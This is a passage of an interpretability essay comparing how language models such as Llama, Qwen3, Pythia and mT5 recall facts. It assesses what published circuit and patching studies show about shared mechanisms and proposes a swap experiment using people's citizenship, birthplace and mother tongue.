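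The number of routes may also depend on how confident a model is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Overwriting 12 selected neurons often made a model give the intermediate answer, "France", instead of "Paris". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Where overwriting the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Across the three models, this happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a model could seem more redundant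 just because it was less confident about the tested facts.

Another approach is to compare only the paths the models use in normal runs, leaving out the alternative paths. Llama and Qwen3 then look less alike, because Qwen3's primary paths end more than three layers later and skip layers more than twice as often. Qwen3's paths skip more often partly because they span more layers and so have more chances to skip one. On average, Llama's primary paths skip about 12% of the layers they span, and Qwen3's skip about 22%.

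It is hard to tell what a normal run uses from runs that an experimenter has altered, though. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that researchers who use activation patching assume, often without saying so, that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. Researchers also have to decide whether counterweights belong to the mechanism, since they are active in normal runs but push against the answer.

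Whether to ignore unused routes also depends on the purpose. Someone predicting a model's ordinary answers can probably ignore them. But someone trying to delete the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German has to consider them, because the model might still reach the answer through one of them.

Researchers can instead use the variation as a baseline. A difference between two models is then evidence of different mechanisms only if it is larger than the differences within one model or between copies of it trained from different seeds. For example, two ordinary searches for GPT-2's name-tracking circuit share 18.5% of their edges. If someone found a fair way to match edges between GPT-2 and another model, an 18% overlap would be about as high as the overlap between two searches on GPT-2 alone. The exact baseline depends on the method. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method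 on the same task, the lowest overlap between repeated searches was 6% when the circuit had to preserve only task performance, and 34% when it had to preserve the model's full output. Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches in Pythia gave different circuits that did the same job.

For Llama and Qwen3, we can compare where the paths end.

| Comparison | Gap in layers | Gap in relative depth |
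|---|---|---|
| Primary paths in Llama and Qwen3 | 3.4 | 8 percentage points |
| Primary and alternative paths in Llama | 9.3 | 29 percentage points |
| Primary and alternative paths in Qwen3 | 10.1 | 28 percentage points |

The two models' primary paths are closer together than two paths to the same fact within either model, but almost any two models would pass this test. The search for alternative paths was allowed to go deeper and was designed to jump as far as possible, so it was likely to find a large gap within each model.

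A fairer baseline would repeat the search on the same model after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as replacing Bill Gates with another person. The rerun without Gates's vectors is a partial example. It changed the average length of the primary paths by only 0.03 layers in Llama and 0.05 in Qwen3, while the two models differ by 2.1 layers. So the choice of what to put in the skipped layers doesn't explain why Qwen3's paths are longer. The choice of facts might explain some of the difference, because Hochman and colleagues selected the 2,000 prompts separately for each model.

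The most important baseline would be how much each model varies when retrained with a new seed, but Hochman and colleagues had only one copy of each. In Pythia, even simple previous-token heads formed in different layers depending on the seed, so two copies of Llama might also finish processing "Merkel" a few layers apart. Until someone measures that variation, the 3.4-layer gap shows that these two trained models differ in average depth, but not that Llama and Qwen3 models in general recall facts by different mechanisms.

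## What published claims about fact recall have tested

Choe and colleagues concluded that differences in design can lead to "fundamentally different mechanisms of factual recall". Sen Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba and a transformer, whose designs differ much more than those Choe and colleagues studied, and concluded that they "share many similarities". Both conclusions rest mainly on evidence about which places in a model recall depends on. Choe and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanisms by which models recall facts remain "insufficiently understood". This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion unless they used "mechanisms" in the conclusion to mean those places.

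Other studies have looked more directly at the steps of recall, in several models at once.

### Recall as a function call

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) introduced the search for the whole circuit behind a recalled fact. The researchers ran circuits from GPT-2 Medium without the rest of the model and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. This test is lenient, since the correct answer "German" could pass in tenth place with the wrong answer "English" ranked above it. Later researchers studied how such circuits change as a model trains on more text, and *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) used them to study one cause of false answers. These circuits show which parts are enough to produce a model's answer, but comparing the steps of two models requires a description that doesn't depend on either model's parts.

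Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compare recall to calling a function in a computer program, where the relation defines the function, the subject is the input and the object is the result. They studied Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers. Using causal tracing on the relation as well as the subject, they found information about the subject at the subject's tokens (layers 0 to 14), information about the relation at the relation's tokens (layers 0 to 10), and the object at the last token (layers 15 to 31).

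They then swapped these vectors between prompts. In the running example, they would replace the vectors at "Bill Gates" in the mother-tongue prompt with those at "Angela Merkel" from a prompt about her profession. If the account is right, the model should then answer "German". Swapping the subject gave the predicted answer 92 to 97% of the time, depending on the relation and the wording. Swapping the relation worked 92 to 95% of the time, and swapping both about 89 to 93%.

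The subject swap is informative because the two prompts are about different attributes. If the early layers had retrieved only Merkel's profession, the model couldn't have found her mother tongue in the swapped vectors. But the look-up and additive algorithms both predict these results, as do the direct and country models, and Wang and Xu didn't test any rival algorithm. They also report a single set of accuracies without specifying which model it describes, so readers can't tell from the figures whether the two models behave alike.

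### Recall in several languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 XL with three multilingual models. Two of these, XGLM and EuroLLM, read from left to right, as GPT-2 does. In the third, mT5, an encoder network reads the whole prompt and a separate decoder network writes the answer.

To find out when each piece of information reaches the last token, they copied the last token's vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language, at the same layer. For example, they could patch from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt that asks for France's official language. If the model answers "París", with the Spanish spelling, the patched vector carries the relation but not yet the language. They could also patch from the same English prompt into a Spanish prompt about Germany's capital. If the model answers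 "Berlin", without the Spanish accent, the vector carries both the relation and the language, but not yet the answer.

In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation arrived in earlier layers than information about the language, while in mT5 both arrived at around the same layers. Causal tracing produced a different grouping of the models.

| Model | Do MLP modules matter early on at the last subject token? | Does the relation reach the last token before the language? |
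|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | Yes | Yes |
| XGLM | No | Yes |
| mT5 | Yes, throughout the encoder | No, at around the same layers |

All the patches came from English prompts, so the order might be different when the patch comes from another language.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes instead, based on 2,862 facts in six languages, that the model recalls the fact by a mechanism centred on English and converts the answer to the required language in late layers. The patching results don't rule this out, because the last token's vector could carry information about the language well before the model uses it. If asked in French for Merkel's mother tongue, one model might fetch "allemand" directly, while another might fetch "German" and translate it. A better test would change only the language information, after the answer has appeared at the last token. The output should switch language if the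 model still has to translate, and stay the same if it doesn't.

### Requests and content in three families

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, all trained to follow instructions. The main questions named two countries and asked which continent the first or the second was in. They looked in the vector at the end of the question for a direction that encodes which of the two countries is being asked about and a two-dimensional space that encodes the continent. They fitted the direction and the space separately for each model.

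They then removed one or the other and measured how much of the correct continent's lead over the other country's continent disappeared. They subtracted from this the largest loss caused by any of eight random changes of the same size. The final test used 24 new pairs of countries, with the layers fixed in advance.

In all three models, removing the request did more damage in an earlier set of layers than in a later one, and in the later set, removing the continent did more damage than removing the request. This is evidence about steps, because it concerns the order in which the answer depends on these two kinds of information. But the agreement covers only the signs of these two differences, and Wei and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply the same layers or the same implementation. Llama's result was also less robust to the choice of countries used to find the request direction.

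The pattern also depends on how the researchers define the request. In Qwen, they built a separate request direction for each pair of countries instead of one for all pairs. Removing these pair-specific directions still did clear damage in the last five layers, where removing the general direction did less damage than random changes. But the pair-specific removals were about five times as large, so either the direction or the size could explain the difference.

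A change from Africa to Asia, fitted on questions with noun answers, also pushed answers from "African" towards "Asian" in all three models. Each model therefore seems to use some of the same continent information for nouns and adjectives. When the prompt assigned a made-up code word to each continent, the change worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use correctly.

### The claims side by side

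The table gives each study's conclusion, what the researchers measured, and the strongest claim about sameness or difference that the measurement supports.

| Study | Conclusion in its own words | What the researchers measured | Sense of sameness | Strongest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | "Recall quality follows a sigmoid" | Quality of recalled references | Function, loosely | Recall improves with size and topic frequency in a similar way across four families |
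| Fouilhé and colleagues | "Most original trends hold at scale" | How often models answer from memory when the prompt contradicts it | Function | Larger models favour memory more, but wording and family also matter |
| Choe and colleagues | "fundamentally different mechanisms" | Effects of restoring, severing and zeroing modules | Location | Early attention matters more in several Qwen models than in most GPT and Llama models |
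| Venkatesh | "Architecture predicts circuit geometry more reliably than scale" | Heads removed before performance falls by 80% | Location | Recall fails after fewer removals in three Qwen models than in three Pythia models |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | "share many similarities" | Effects of patching and editing, and fit of linear maps | Location, with some evidence on features | Mamba and Pythia depend on the same token positions in a similar order |
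| Hochman and colleagues | "multiple, functionally-equivalent paths" | Sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact | Location | Llama and Qwen3 can each recall most of the tested facts through more than one set of layers |
| Wang and Xu | "distinct, separable components" | Answers after swapping subject and relation vectors | Algorithm, coarsely | At least one of two models keeps subject and relation information separable |
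| Fierro and colleagues | English mechanisms "largely apply" | Effects of tracing, blocking and patching across languages | Location and algorithm | Two left-to-right models add the relation before the language |
| Wei and colleagues | "routing–content handoff" | Damage from removing request or continent information | Algorithm, coarsely | Three models come to depend less on one measure of the request while still depending on the continent |

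Even Choe and colleagues' location claim needs another check. They measured how much restoring each module raised the probability of the right answer, but Fierro and colleagues found that probabilities can exaggerate some effects compared with the raw scores from which a model calculates them. In EuroLLM, probabilities exaggerated the effect of attention at the last subject token, among others, and that is where Qwen seemed unusual. Repeating the Qwen traces with raw scores would show whether the choice of measure contributed to the difference.

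Hochman and colleagues also have some evidence about the steps of recall. At the subject's name, they gave all later layers the finished vector but filled the earlier layers with another person's vectors. Llama then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of primary paths, and Qwen3 failed for 56%. So in both models, many facts also depend on what other tokens read from the name before its vector is finished. This complicates any account in which the model finishes the subject's vector before reading from it, but it doesn't show which alternative each model follows.

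Wei and colleagues came closest to testing rival algorithms on several models. When a question names two countries, a model could retrieve only the requested fact, or retrieve both and then choose between them. They looked for a way to switch the choice while leaving both facts usable. The switch worked for capital cities in a version of Qwen without instruction training, on 60 to 77% of questions at each of three layers. The instruction-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma all failed an earlier check. Wei and colleagues rightly don't conclude that these models never choose between retrieved facts, because their linear method may have missed how the models represent the choice.

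### From different places to different algorithms

EuroLLM and XGLM may follow similar steps in different places, like the country model and its padded copy. Only EuroLLM has the early MLP site, but both models add the relation before the language. They may still differ in finer steps.

The difference that Choe and colleagues report is more informative than a difference in layer number, because only attention can bring in information from earlier tokens. However, an attention head can also attend to the token at its own position. If it attends only to that token, it applies a fixed matrix to the token's vector, which an MLP module could also learn to do. Qwen's early heads could therefore be doing what MLP modules do in GPT-2 if they mostly attend to the subject's own token. To show that the steps differ, researchers would need to know which tokens those heads attend to and what they add.

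The token positions that matter for recall can also change within a single model. When Choe and colleagues used one-token subjects, the token just after the subject became more important in all four models they tested. They suggest that a model can't gather enough information at a single token, so it continues at the next one. If so, these positions could differ between two models just because one splits names into more tokens.

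### From similar places to the same mechanism

Two models may use the same component at the same token position without sharing a fact-recall mechanism. EuroLLM and mT5 both depend on MLP modules at the last subject token, but the relation and the language seem to reach the last token in a different order in the two models. The match in token position between Mamba and Pythia is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since both models process text from left to right.

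The linear maps that Sen Sharma and colleagues fitted are somewhat better evidence, because they concern how a model gets from a subject to an object. In both models, the maps did badly on relations with many possible answers. But five examples per map may be too few for a relation with dozens of answers. The maps could therefore fail in both models even if the models recalled those facts differently.

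Matching locations would be stronger evidence if the same change at those locations also had the same effect in both models. This test can distinguish two algorithms only if the change would affect them differently.

### From a difference between families to architecture as its cause

Venkatesh attributes the difference between Qwen and Pythia to grouped-query attention, although the two families also differ in their training. With only two families, testing more sizes of each doesn't help separate the causes.

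The same pattern appeared on two tasks that don't involve recalling facts, but it depends on counting removals rather than query heads. On name tracking, Pythia's performance fell by 80% after two to five removals, compared with one in every Qwen model. But one removal in Qwen disables six or seven query heads, so Qwen needs more query heads removed than Pythia does. On copying a repeated sequence, the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals, and the Qwen models needed two to six. Qwen's range is 14 to 42 when counted in query heads, which overlaps with Pythia's.

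Llama also uses grouped-query attention, so testing it could provide a simple check. If the same procedure needed dozens of removals in Llama, grouped-query attention alone couldn't explain Qwen's result. If it needed only one, that explanation would become more plausible, though Llama and Qwen have other things in common.

Fierro and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for mT5. Its decoder can read the same finished encoder vectors at every layer, so there is no advantage in collecting the relation first and the language later. In a left-to-right model, the vectors of earlier tokens change from layer to layer, so it can help to read each one when the relevant information is clearest. The design might therefore affect the order of steps, but mT5 also had different training data and a different training task.

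Researchers could isolate the effect of design by training models with standard and grouped-query attention on each of two text collections, keeping everything else the same. Each of the four combinations would need several random seeds. If attention type is the cause, the difference between attention types should appear with both collections and be larger than the differences between seeds.

### A test of the algorithm

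A direct test could examine how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B recall a person's mother tongue. A model could use at least three algorithms: look up the language directly, infer it from the person's country of citizenship, or infer it from their country of birth. Henry Kissinger was an American citizen born in Germany, so inferring from citizenship would give "English", while the other two algorithms would both give "German". Linus Torvalds was born in Finland but grew up speaking Swedish, so his case can distinguish direct lookup from inference based on birthplace.

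The researchers would need people whose mother tongue, citizenship and birthplace both models recall consistently when given the same prompts. The prompts should start with the name, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", because a left-to-right model then computes the same vector at "Merkel" whatever the rest of the prompt asks. The researchers can therefore use questions about citizenship to find where the model represents citizenship, then test whether the model uses that information to recall the mother tongue.

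The experiment would have four steps.

1. In each model separately, find directions at the last subject token that carry citizenship. Swapping them between two people should swap the model's answers about citizenship but leave its answers about birthplace alone. Use no questions about mother tongue in this step, so that the fit can't build in the result. Find directions for birthplace in the same way.
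2. Find directions for mother tongue that leave the answers about citizenship and birthplace alone. This step needs many people like Kissinger and Torvalds, because for most people the language and the country go together.
3. Choose the layers for each model with a second group of people, then fix them. The layers don't have to match between models.
4. Make the same swaps in both models with a third group of people, and count how often the answer changes to the predicted language.

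The table shows what each algorithm predicts for the prompt "Emmanuel Macron's mother tongue is".

| What replaces the corresponding part of Macron's vector | Direct look-up | Through citizenship | Through birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger's citizenship | French | English | French |
| Torvalds's birthplace | French | French | Finnish |
| Kissinger's mother tongue | German | French or German | French or German |
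| A random change of the same size | French | French | French |

The mother-tongue swap can't by itself identify the algorithm, because a model that derives the language from the country might compute it at the person's name. The swap is still a useful check that changes at this position can affect the answer. The country swaps also need to cover the early layers, because the model might already have used the country before the layer where a later swap is made.

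Counting changed answers is safer than comparing effect sizes, because score scales differ between models. Wei and colleagues avoid ranking their three models by effect size for this reason.

Several controls would help to interpret the results.

- **Random changes.** Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, show why these matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing ten components involved in judging text lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%. That looks like evidence that the components store medical knowledge, but removing equally large random sets lowered accuracy to about 20%.
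- **A second seed.** The researchers should run the whole procedure on two models that differ only in their random seed, such as two Pythia models. If the models know too few suitable people, the researchers could teach both the same invented ones.
- **A known different algorithm.** The researchers could train one small network to look up languages directly and another to go through citizenship. They could check the second by teaching it only the citizenship of some invented people and asking for their languages. If ordinary training didn't produce the intended algorithms, they could train the networks to respond correctly to the swaps, using different people for the test.
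- **A known identical algorithm.** A padded or rotated copy of a model should give the same results as the original once the researchers have fitted its directions separately.

Suppose that citizenship swaps produce the predicted language for 74% of pairs of people in Llama and 69% in Qwen3. Suppose also that two seeds of one model differ by about five points, and that the two networks known to use different algorithms differ by 70 points. This would be good evidence that Llama and Qwen3 both usually use a person's citizenship to recall their language. To count as having the same mechanism, the models would also need to use citizenship for the same people, because each could use it for about 70% of people but not the same 70%.

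If Qwen3's figure were 4% instead, the models would probably be using different algorithms, provided that citizenship swaps still changed Qwen3's answers about citizenship and mother-tongue swaps changed its answers about language. Otherwise, the low figure might only mean that the researchers had failed to find the right directions. If no swap affected either model, the test would not show whether they use the same algorithm.

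Two models that both use citizenship as an intermediate step could still differ in how they use the relation. The researchers could test this by adding the swap between the mother-tongue and profession prompts that distinguishes the look-up algorithm from the additive one.
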